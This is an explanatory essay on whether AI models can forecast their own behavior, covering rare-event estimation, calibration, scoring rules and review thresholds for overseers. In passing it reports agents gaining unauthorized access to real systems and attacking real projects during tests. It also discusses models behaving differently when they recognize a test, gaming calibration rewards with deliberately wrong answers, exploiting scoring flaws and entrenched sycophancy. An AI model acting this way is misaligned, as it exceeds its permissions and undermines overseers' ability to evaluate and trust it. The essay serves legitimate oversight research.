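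Searching large collections of past runs can reveal rarer acts, but the rate depends heavily on which runs are counted. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. It found them among roughly 141,000 records of cyber tests where it thought Claude might have had internet access. After finding a fourth, it searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The first search gives a rate of one in 47,000 and the second one in 120 million, for mostly the same incidents. In AISI's test, Mythos 5's rate of unsanctioned actions was about one in five.

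When a model is asked how often it would attack a real system, any of these orders of magnitude could be a defensible answer unless the question specifies the kind of task, the tools and the safeguards.

### Extrapolating from outside

Researchers can sometimes forecast a rare behavior without waiting for it to happen or asking the model about it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that a given prompt produces the behavior, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. If the behavior is a specific piece of text, they can compute this by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to each token, so they can measure a rate of one in a billion without running the prompt a billion times.

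Most prompts have rates so low that they hardly matter. The risk comes from the few with the highest rates, and a larger set of prompts will usually include worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each rate p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above s should fall roughly along a straight line. The researchers fit that line to the worst prompts in their test and extend it to much larger numbers of prompts.

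As an invented example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a rate of at least e⁻²⁰, or about two in a billion, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts has halved the exponent. If the line continues, each further tenfold increase will halve it again.

| One prompt in | Has a rate of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0000002% |
| 1,000 | 0.005% |
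| 10,000 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% |

Someone who ran 1,000 of these prompts once each would almost certainly not see the behavior. But the line implies that running a million prompts once each would produce it about four times, and that the worst of those prompts would produce it in more than a quarter of runs.

Jones and colleagues found that they could predict when behaviors would emerge with up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The behaviors included helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and acting to gain power.

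The method assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones people will send later, but a new kind of user or attack could bring prompts that the line doesn't describe. Someone also has to choose the behavior in advance, and AISI had not expected agents to use their internet access against real people. The rate of an attack that takes hundreds of steps is even harder to estimate, because the attack has no single text whose probability can be computed. Estimating its rate on even one task may require many full runs.

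Later work relies more on simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 documentation for GPT-6.1 Sol, which has a section on forecasting misaligned behavior by simulating deployment with traffic from the company's internal use of Codex, its coding agent. Real traffic should make the cases more representative, but when the simulations show no misaligned behavior, the 3/n rule still limits how low a rate they can establish.

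Because attacks are rare, each of AISI's 100 scenarios starts the agent in a situation where an attack is tempting. The overall attack rate is the share of ordinary tasks that lead to such a situation multiplied by how often the model attacks once there. If one task in 10,000 led to such a situation and the model attacked in 60% of those, the overall rate would be six in 100,000. A few hundred simulated runs are enough to estimate the 60%, but the one in 10,000 has to come from records of real use.

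### When the model recognizes the test

All these estimates depend on a model behaving in tests as it does elsewhere, but a model that recognizes a test may act differently. If it believes its targets are simulated, it may attack when it otherwise wouldn't, which makes the measured rate too high. If it realizes the test is about its own alignment, it may behave better than usual, which makes the rate too low.

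Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated in 89% of runs, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models, which attacked much less, did so far more often. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the lower attack rates, while AISI says it can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test.

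The trend has continued. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity and found signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

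Suppose a model recognizes 90% of test runs as tests and always behaves well in those. If it behaves well in all 300 runs, only about 30 of them are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test. At 95% confidence, those 30 runs rule out only misbehavior rates above about 10%, whereas 300 such runs would rule out rates above about 1%.

Evaluators can't reliably identify the runs in which the model recognized the test, so they can't simply discard those runs. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterward what the test was for, it said 45% of the time that the test was about alignment, although it had rarely raised that possibility while working. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so it is unclear how often the model recognized the test during the runs.

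This also affects how researchers check self-predictions. A question such as "Would you attack a real person's project?" sounds like part of an alignment test, and the scenario used to check the answer may too. If a model predicts a 0% chance and then behaves well because it recognizes the scenario as a test, its prediction would meet every standard in the first section on those runs but could still be wrong about ordinary use.

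Models also sometimes suspect they are in a simulation when they aren't. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI figure of 0.76% for how often this happened in the company's internal use. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Forecasts should be judged the same way, so if a model predicts that it will never attack a real person and then attacks one because it believes the person is simulated, the prediction was wrong.

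## Training models to predict themselves

Few of the models in these experiments were trained to predict their own behavior, which may partly explain their poor results. Blandfort and Pawar point out that ordinary training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. A developer could add such a reward, but the kind of predictions the model learns to make would depend on how the reward works.

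### What each reward teaches

Suppose a model shows some behavior in 70% of runs of a prompt. A developer repeatedly asks the model to forecast the behavior, runs the prompt, and gives a reward that depends on the forecast and the outcome. Training then moves the forecast toward the one with the highest average reward.

A *scoring rule* is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a score. It is *proper* if no forecast has a better expected score than the actual probability, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast has a worse one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. For example, the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is lowest only when the forecast equals the actual rate, here 70%.

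Absolute error is not a proper scoring rule. If a model does something in 70% of runs and forecasts it with probability p, its expected error is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so the best forecast is 100%. Rewarding correct yes-or-no guesses has the same effect, because a model is right most often if it always gives the more likely answer.

A developer could also penalize only the signed bias over a batch of prompts, but even the reversed forecaster from the first section would avoid that penalty.

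| What the developer rewards | Best forecast when the rate is 0.7 | Standard it trains for |
|---|---|---|
| Low squared error, or a good logarithmic score | 0.7 | Calibration |
| Low absolute error | 1 | Per-instance accuracy |
| Correct yes-or-no guesses | "Yes" | Per-instance accuracy |
| Low average bias over a batch | Anything, if other forecasts compensate | Mean-unbiasedness |

With a proper scoring rule, the developer can train on one run per forecast instead of first measuring how often the behavior occurs, because chance variation in the outcomes averages out over many examples.

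But a model that can't tell high-rate prompts from low-rate ones minimizes its expected squared error by forecasting the average rate for all of them, as the flat forecaster did. Training on squared error therefore leads toward calibration across cases, but it reaches distributional calibration only if the model can also recognize which prompts have which rates.

### Rewarding answers and confidence together

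In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues used the Brier score to train a model that answers a question and then states its confidence. As with P(True), the model rates an answer it has already given, but the same reasoning applies to a forecast made in advance.

Rewarding the Brier score alone would create an easy way to cheat. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer, state 0% confidence, and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that rewarded only calibration have this weakness. Their own reward is 1 point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability r of being right and the model states confidence p, the expected reward is

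r² − (p − r)².

The second term is smallest when the confidence is accurate. The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer.

The result doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence still earns 0 in total. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. The honest answer does better only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. This happens because the logarithmic score's penalties have no upper limit, so they can outweigh the point for being correct.

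The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. In a separate experiment, they trained it on math problems. The table compares their reward with the usual one, which only rewards correct answers.

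| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other sets, after HotpotQA training | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
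| Math | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Math | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

A model would get the figures in the first row by stating 100% confidence every time. The new reward greatly improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the improvement in the Brier score came from lowering the average confidence, since a model with 62.1% accuracy would score about 0.24 by always stating 62%. But discrimination also rose, so the model learned something about which of its answers were more likely to be correct.

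Prompting alone helped much less. When the model trained only on correctness wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without writing the analysis.

The model was much less well calibrated on other kinds of question, with an ECE of 0.21. On some of them, it also gave high confidence to contradictory answers. When researchers sampled several different answers to a question with only one right answer, the model's confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

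### A better score from more predictable behavior

A proper scoring rule rewards accurate forecasts of a fixed probability. But when a model forecasts its own behavior, training may change the behavior as well as the forecast.

When a forecast equals the actual rate r, its expected squared error is r(1 − r). That is 0.25 for a behavior that occurs in half of runs, 0.09 for one that occurs in 10% or 90%, and 0 for one that always or never occurs. A model can therefore improve its score by behaving more predictably, even if its forecasts already matched the actual rates.

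If an agent ignores a certain instruction in 60% of runs and forecasts 60%, its expected squared error is 0.24. If it starts to ignore the instruction every time and forecasts 100%, the error falls to 0. Obeying every time and forecasting 0% would do just as well, but gradual training is more likely to lead to the first result because, with matching forecasts, raising the rate from 60% to 65% lowers the expected error, while reducing it to 55% raises the error. For behaviors that start below 50%, training pushes the rate toward 0%.

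A separate reward can set the direction, as the point for correct answers did for Damani and colleagues, but it has to be large enough. Suppose the developer subtracts w points each time the agent ignores the instruction. With truthful forecasts, the expected reward is

−wr − r(1 − r).

With w = 0.5, the reward is highest when the agent never ignores the instruction. But when the agent ignores it in more than 75% of runs, small increases in that rate raise the reward, so training could still push an agent that ignores the instruction in 80% of runs toward doing so every time. If w is 1 or more, lowering the rate always raises the reward.

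A developer can remove the direct incentive by using the score to train only the forecasts, not the behavior they describe. But the same network produces both, so training the forecasts may still change the behavior.

### Forecasts that influence the behavior

A forecast can also affect behavior directly. Kocielnik and colleagues' results suggest that a model tends to follow a policy it has just considered, at least within the same conversation. A model that predicts "I will probably refuse" could therefore become more likely to refuse.

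Suppose that after a forecast of p, the behavior occurs at the rate

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A forecast p is *self-fulfilling* if f(p) = p, meaning that the behavior occurs exactly as often as the model predicted. This equation simplifies to p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so the self-fulfilling forecasts are 0, 0.5 and 1.

All three are perfectly calibrated. If the behavior is deleting a file that the user wanted to keep, an agent that forecasts 0 never deletes it and an agent that forecasts 1 always does. Calibration doesn't distinguish the desirable agent from the undesirable one, and neither does the Brier score, because both forecasts have an expected error of 0.

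The forecast a model ends up with can depend on its first forecast. Suppose a developer repeatedly measures how often a behavior occurs and trains the model to forecast that rate, and each new forecast changes the behavior. A first forecast of 0.40 leads to a rate of 0.35, then 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, and eventually close to 0. A first forecast of 0.60 leads to 0.65, then 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. A forecast of 0.5 is self-fulfilling but unstable, because any small error grows with each round.

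*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2023) studied this problem for AI systems that forecast events in the world. In its example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-fulfilling. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier score, though the 90% forecast is much worse for the bank.

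They also found that the forecast with the best expected score is often not self-fulfilling, and so is inaccurate. Suppose a behavior occurs at a rate of 0.2 + 0.5p, where p is the model's forecast of that rate. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, with an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 0 gets a better score, with an expected squared error of 0.20, even though the model would still show the behavior in a fifth of runs.

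Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some cases. For yes-or-no outcomes, a developer who knows how strongly forecasts affect events can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as desired. But such rules are impractical because they reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

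One remedy is to treat the outcome as fixed whenever training updates the forecast, so that training doesn't reward the model for influencing the outcome. Under suitable conditions, this leads to accurate forecasts. According to *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which accurate forecast the model reaches depends on the starting point and the details of the procedure, so the developer still has to check whether the resulting behavior is acceptable.

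The risk is smaller when only one forecast can be accurate. A reply in the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests that the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" should perhaps apply only when at least two different forecasts could be accurate. Asking for the forecast in a separate conversation also keeps it from directly influencing the behavior, but training on forecasts can still change the model.

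### Training models on their own records

Blandfort and Pawar measured such a change when they trained four models on records of their own behavior. The records came from yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, each about a particular trait or opinion. In some questions "yes" expresses the trait, and in others "no" does. A model that tends to say "yes" whatever the question will seem to have the trait more often in the first kind. They called this difference the acquiescence gap. They chose it because it varies a good deal between models, so general knowledge of AI systems is little help in predicting it.

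In training, a model saw several example questions and had to predict how many of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes". The correct response was its own measured rate, such as 83. The researchers then tested it on 40 categories left out of training. They also measured its behavior again, since the training might have changed it. The middle three columns give the correlation between forecast and measured gaps.

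| Model | Before training | After, against new behavior | After, against old behavior | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting themselves on this measure, but their behavior also changed. Llama's changed most, with its gap moving by 27 percentage points. After training, Qwen's forecasts matched its old behavior better than its new behavior. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training works best when it changes behavior least. But four models are weak evidence, and DeepSeek, which changed least, had the least accurate forecasts after training.

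The improvement mostly didn't carry over to the nine evaluations in their main study. The clearest gain was on DiscrimEval, the test of demographic bias, where the correlation between Gemma's forecasts and its behavior rose by 0.41. But the average behavior of other models also predicted Gemma's behavior better than before, by 0.12. Gemma had become more like other models and therefore easier to predict, even without using its forecasts. Subtracting the 0.12 leaves a gain of 0.29 that may reflect better self-knowledge. For the other three models, the remaining gain was between 0.07 and 0.14.

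The researchers found that training did not consistently improve models' forecasts of their own sycophancy or exam accuracy. It also did not consistently improve the forecasts that models made after seeing the exact test items, which had been the most accurate kind of self-forecast.

Another version trained models to predict how far their rate differed from a typical model's, such as "17 fewer", which directly targets what is specific to each model. On DiscrimEval, this raised Gemma's remaining gain to 0.40, but DeepSeek's was slightly negative.

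Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues used, with 30,000 examples in which a model predicts a property of its answer to a single prompt. The table compares the training's effects on such predictions and on forecasts of how often a model would show the behaviors in the evaluations.

| Model | Accuracy on single prompts | Correlation of forecast and actual rates |
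|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | +0.18 → +0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | +0.13 → +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 |

Models can therefore learn to predict their next answer without getting much better at predicting how they behave across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about its upcoming answer, so training only has to teach it to report that information. In their account, no single prompt makes the model compute how often it gives in to users in general, so training can only teach it to memorize a rate for each kind of question, which wouldn't help with other kinds.

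Researchers could test whether the difficulty lies in combining many cases by asking a model about each test item separately and averaging its forecasts. If it does, the average should be more accurate than the overall rate the model predicts when shown all the items at once.

### Changing the description or the behavior

When a model's description of itself doesn't match its behavior, training can change either one. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls changing the description *self-description* and changing the behavior *self-alignment*. If a model says it refuses a kind of request but usually answers, self-description would teach it to say that it usually answers, and self-alignment would teach it to refuse.

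They argue that ordinary training allows such mismatches because it judges each response separately. A model can learn to give a plausible account of itself in one conversation and a helpful answer in another, and training never compares the two. They propose rewarding sets of responses for being consistent with each other. For calibration, a developer would ask a model for its chance of answering a question correctly, sample several answers, and use a proper scoring rule to compare the forecast with the share that were correct. This resembles how Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK). Unlike many other consistency checks, it requires an outside source of correct answers.

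In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of training. In their first experiment, a model learned to imitate flips of 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For half of the coins, it saw example flips but never the probability. The researchers then rewarded it for stating probabilities that fit its own flips, using the logarithmic score. They trained it this way on 40 of those coins and tested it on the other ten.

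On the ten test coins, the model's stated probabilities explained 24% of the variation in its own rates of heads before this training and 64% afterward. Another model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 training coins did about as well (62%). The test coins' probabilities were evenly spaced between 0.1 and 0.9, so 64% implies a typical error of roughly 15 percentage points, which is still far from distributional calibration.

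The second experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and requests that test a model's safety rules. The model wrote a short description of how it handles a category of request, such as requests that encourage hate speech. A panel of AI judges scored whether its responses followed the description. The researchers trained only the descriptions, only the behavior, or both.

To test the descriptions, the researchers had Google's Gemini read each one and write new requests that the model should refuse if the description was accurate. To test safety, they used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

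| Training | Refused when the description implied it would | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 15% |
| Behavior only | 62% | 0.5% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% |
| Descriptions only | 92% | Somewhat below 15% |

Training the model's descriptions of its own behavior made them much better guides to what it would refuse. Training the behavior made the model safer, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 10%. In a separate test with 400 borderline requests, Gemini predicted the behavior-trained model's refusals less accurately with that model's descriptions than without them.

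The reward in this experiment favors descriptions of the model's typical behavior over descriptions that give accurate rates. During training, the judges compare each candidate description with the model's single most probable response to a request. If the model refuses a request 70% of the time, "I refuse" fits that response every time, and the 30% of responses that aren't refusals never lower its reward. Pres and colleagues note that comparing many descriptions with many responses would come closer to matching the full distribution.

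Rewarding consistency also gives models new ways to cheat. In early attempts, the model often claimed to follow the principle "be safe" in every situation, which is hard to contradict but useless for prediction. A model that says it refuses everything, and does so, is perfectly consistent too. To prevent this, the researchers asked for specific conditions in each description and penalized refusals that the description didn't call for. They expect the method to miss rare behaviors, because it only rewards descriptions of behavior that occurs during training.

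Pres and colleagues also acknowledge a more general safety objection in their position paper. Strong pressure to be consistent might lead a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognize when it is being tested and hide bad behavior. They reply that a model that describes itself accurately should be easier to oversee, and might even report an intention to deceive. Their reply depends on training having taught the model to describe all its behavior honestly, including behavior the training never sampled.

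### When consistency preserves a fault

A model can be consistent by always behaving badly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this with 108 models, each deliberately trained to have one of four faults. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which reward a model for giving consistent answers across different samples, wordings or formats.

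| Fault | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Broad misbehavior learned from narrow bad examples | 72% |
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | 63% |
| Relying on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Confirming users' wrong answers (sycophancy) | 25% |

Sycophancy usually got worse. One method trains a model to process a prompt containing a misleading cue as if the cue were absent. This cut exploitation of scoring flaws by an average of 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19.

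Africa and Mani suggest that the difference depends on how stable each fault is. Sycophantic answers followed much the same pattern of agreement and praise every time, so training for consistency reinforced it. Attempts to exploit the scoring varied widely and were easier to disrupt. Part of the improvement on the less stable faults came from training a model on its own outputs, which worked about as well without selecting them for consistency. Training without that selection did not increase sycophancy, so the increase seems to come from selecting or revising answers.

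Among the Llama models Africa and Mani compared, consistency training increased sycophancy by about 20 points on average in base models but had almost no effect in models already trained to follow instructions. Earlier researchers had used similar methods to reduce sycophancy in ordinary models. Africa and Mani explain that those models usually gave good answers without the misleading cue, so the training taught them to keep giving them. Their own models were already sycophantic, so the answers they learned to repeat were often sycophantic too.

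These experiments mostly compared answers with other answers, so they don't directly test training on self-predictions. The same objection still applies to training behavior to match a description. In Self-CTRL, this training made the model safer because its stated rules were stricter than its behavior. But if a model accurately says that it usually defers to users, training it to match that statement more consistently could make it defer every time. This would make its behavior worse, even though it would be easier to predict.

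Training only the descriptions avoids that incentive, but doesn't guarantee that behavior stays the same. In Self-CTRL, this training also made harmful requests slightly less successful, despite a penalty meant to limit changes in behavior. Africa and Mani recommend correcting stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training, and testing models again afterward. Retesting matters for self-predictions too, because a prediction that was accurate before training may be wrong afterward.

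## What an overseer needs from a self-prediction

An overseer rarely needs a forecast to be right in every respect. Forecasts that are useful for deciding how many people to hire for cleanup can be useless for choosing which of today's tasks to check. Forecasts good enough for either purpose may still not be good enough for deciding whether to let an agent wipe a disk.

### Planning the workload

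Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a week, and each serious mistake takes a person two hours to fix. The overseer needs the expected number of mistakes, which is the sum of the actual mistake rates over all the tasks. If the agent's forecasts are mean-unbiased and average 3%, the overseer should plan for 300 mistakes and 600 hours of work, regardless of which tasks received which forecasts. With a signed bias of −0.02, the same 3% average would mean 500 expected mistakes and 1,000 hours.

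This works only if next week's tasks resemble the ones on which the forecasts proved unbiased. The mistakes must also take similar amounts of work to fix. If a damaged database takes a day to repair and a formatting error takes ten minutes, the forecasts have to be unbiased for each kind of mistake. An overseer with good records from last month may not need to ask the model, since the records contain the same average.

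### When a review is worth its cost

Choosing which cases to review takes more. Let c be the cost of reviewing a case, h the cost of the harm if it happens, and p the probability that it will happen without a review. Assume for now that a review always prevents the harm. Skipping the review has an expected cost of ph, and doing it costs c, so the overseer should review when ph is greater than c, or

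p > c/h.

If the harm is 50 times as bad as the burden of a review, a review is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 0.02. If reviewers catch only half of the harms, a review prevents half as much harm on average, so the threshold doubles to 0.04.

Now suppose that every case has an actual rate of 0.05, but the model reports 0.01 for half of them and 0.09 for the other half. The reports average 0.05, so they are mean-unbiased. Every case is above the review threshold, but the half reported at 0.01 would not be reviewed. For 100 cases, reviewing everything would cost 100. Following the reports would cost 50 for reviews and an expected 125 for harm in the 50 unreviewed cases, or 175 in all. Reporting 0.05 for every case would have led to the right decision each time.

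The ECE of these reports is only 0.04, lower than that of most models in the earlier sections. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) proposes measuring instead how much a decision-maker loses by trusting the forecasts. The two measures can differ widely, because this loss depends less on the size of an error than on whether it moves the forecast across the threshold for review. If the forecast is 0.3 and the true rate is 0.6, the error is large, but the overseer reviews the case either way. A forecast of 0.01 for a case with a rate of 0.05 is off by much less, yet it leads the overseer to skip a review that the true rate would have called for.

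The overseer therefore needs calibration mainly near the threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* defines a risk model as calibrated at a particular value r if the event occurs in a share r of the cases that receive the forecast r. Self-predictions are poorly suited to a threshold as low as 0.02. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, most of the models' answers about themselves were exactly 0%, and all of those cases would go through without review. Asking for a number of runs out of 10,000 instead of a whole-number percentage would let a model express a rate of 0.5%, though it wouldn't improve the model's estimate.

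Some overseers have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a threshold. If they can check 200 cases a day, they should check the 200 with the highest forecast risk, assuming failures would be about equally harmful. This choice depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it requires discrimination. Overseers need calibration only if they also want to know whether 200 checks are enough.

### Four levels of calibration in medicine

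Doctors who use risk models face the same problem, since they treat a patient when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues describe this threshold in terms of odds in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. A threshold of 0.2 means odds of 1 to 4, so treating one patient who needs it justifies treating four who don't. The review rule works the same way. If the loss is 1 for a review and 50 for skipping a necessary one, an unnecessary review wastes 1 and a necessary one saves 49, so the threshold is odds of 1 to 49, or a probability of 0.02.

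They distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to match | Equivalent for self-predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average forecast and the overall rate | Mean-unbiased |
| Weak | The average and the general spread of the forecasts | None used so far |
| Moderate | Each forecast and the rate among cases that received it | Calibrated across cases |
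| Strong | Each forecast and the rate for every combination of patient characteristics in the model | Distributionally calibrated, roughly |

Weak calibration depends on the intercept and slope of a curve fitted to forecasts and outcomes. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, too high for high risks and too low for low risks.

Van Calster and colleagues prove that using a moderately calibrated risk model is never worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The same reasoning applies to reviews. If the forecasts are calibrated, the behavior occurs in a share p of the cases with a forecast of p, so reviewing all of those cases leads to a smaller loss than skipping them exactly when p is above c/h. The rule picks the option with the smaller loss for each group, so its total loss can't exceed that of reviewing everything or reviewing nothing. Mean calibration does not guarantee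 this. In the example above, using the mean-unbiased reports led to a loss of 175, when reviewing everything would have led to a loss of 100.

The guarantee is modest, because the flat forecaster satisfies it by giving every case the same prediction. The overseer would save more money only if the predictions discriminated better between cases.

Strong calibration would lead to even better decisions, but Van Calster and colleagues call it utopian. A risk model would need exactly the right form and practically unlimited data, and trying to achieve this tends to produce complicated models that fit noise. Strong calibration is also hard to test for, because many combinations of characteristics occur in only one patient.

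With language models, unlike with patients, an overseer can run the same prompt a hundred times and so check strong calibration on chosen prompts, even if no model achieves it in general. Checking moderate calibration also takes many runs when the behavior is uncommon. Van Calster and colleagues recommend at least 200 cases with the event and 200 without it before drawing a full calibration curve. For a behavior that occurs 2% of the time, that requires about 10,000 runs.

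### Errors hidden inside a group

Calibrated forecasts can still be badly wrong about cases that an overseer could easily have told apart. Suppose an agent forecasts a 1% chance of harm on each of 1,000 tasks and does harm in ten of them, so its forecasts are calibrated. If all ten were among the 50 tasks in which the agent had permission to delete files, the rate of harm was 20% in those tasks and zero in the rest. Suppose also that each harm counts as a loss of 50 and each review as a loss of 1, so the overseer reviews only tasks with forecasts above 2%. The overseer then reviews nothing, and the total loss is 500. Reviewing just those 50 tasks would have reduced it to 50.

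Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) studied this problem out of concern for fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. A bank could give every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average probability of repaying a loan. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but its creditworthy members would still be unable to borrow. They propose *multicalibration*, which requires forecasts to be calibrated, within a small margin, inside every group in a chosen collection. The groups may be very numerous and may overlap.

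Their procedure needs only records of outcomes. It starts with a set of forecasts and looks for a group where the outcome rate among cases with similar forecasts differs noticeably from those forecasts. It moves those forecasts toward the observed rate, then repeats the search until no such group remains. The corrections protect the groups without increasing the forecasts' squared error. The groups have to be large enough to estimate their outcome rates reliably from the records.

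Calibration in every possible group would require a perfect forecast for each case, which no limited set of records can provide. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require it only for groups that someone could have identified in advance. In their example, a forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The mayor complains that the forecasts were too gloomy about the two sunny days, but nobody could have picked those days out beforehand. Similarly, one bad run doesn't discredit a forecast of 1%, but a cluster of bad runs among tasks with deletion rights does, because those tasks could have been identified in advance.

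For an AI agent, it would make sense to group self-predictions by factors such as the tools it can use, whether its actions can be undone, and how long the task is. Predictions calibrated within each group would come much closer to what a reviewer needs than predictions calibrated only overall.

### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can also be calibrated without knowing anything about what it is forecasting. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, the opponent can always make its forecasts miscalibrated, for example by making it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But by choosing its forecasts partly at random, the forecaster can get as close to calibration as it likes in the long run, whatever outcomes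 the opponent chooses.

One simple way to do this uses only the forecaster's own record. Suppose it can announce 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. A forecast of 0% can never have been too high, and one of 100% can never have been too low. So there are two neighboring values, say 30% and 40%, where the lower one has been too low (or right) and the higher one too high (or right). The forecaster picks between those two at random, with odds chosen so that the errors offset each other. Rain adds to the error at 30% and reduces the error at 40%, while a dry day does the reverse. Either way, the two effects nearly cancel on average, so the errors stay small compared with the growing number of days.

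A method that forecasts from past outcomes can stay calibrated even when those outcomes contain no information about the next one. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes that calibration alone can't distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure. A model that received regular feedback on its behavior could keep its forecasts calibrated without learning which of its tasks were dangerous, so an overseer should also check how well the forecasts distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones.

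### What records can repair

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, separate the two qualities by writing the Brier score as the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. They think of a forecaster as sorting days into bins and labeling each bin with a probability, such as 70%. The *calibration score* is the average squared gap between a bin's label and how often the event occurred in that bin. The *refinement score* is the average variance of outcomes within the bins, and it is low when the days in each bin have similar outcomes.

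An overseer can use past records to correct the labels. If it rained on 40% of the days with a 70% forecast, the overseer can read every "70%" as 40%. This removes the calibration part of the score and leaves the refinement part unchanged, because the days stay in the same bins.

In the review example, the overseer would find that cases reported at 0.01 and cases reported at 0.09 both have a rate of 0.05, and would start reviewing all of them. The reversed forecaster from the first section gave 0.1 to high-rate prompts and 0.9 to low-rate ones. Swapping those labels makes it perfectly calibrated and lowers its Brier score from 0.73 to 0.09. Relabeling doesn't improve the flat forecaster, because all its cases are in one bin and would get the same new label.

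Language models show the same pattern. Barkan and colleagues offered models programming contracts with equal stakes for success and failure (*Do LLMs know what they're capable of?*). GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that taking its forecasts at face value meant accepting every contract, which made no profit when half the contracts were solvable. Using past results to choose a stricter cutoff raised the profit to about 0.1 per contract, but a perfect forecaster would have made 0.5. The remaining shortfall was due to weak discrimination, which the new cutoff couldn't improve.

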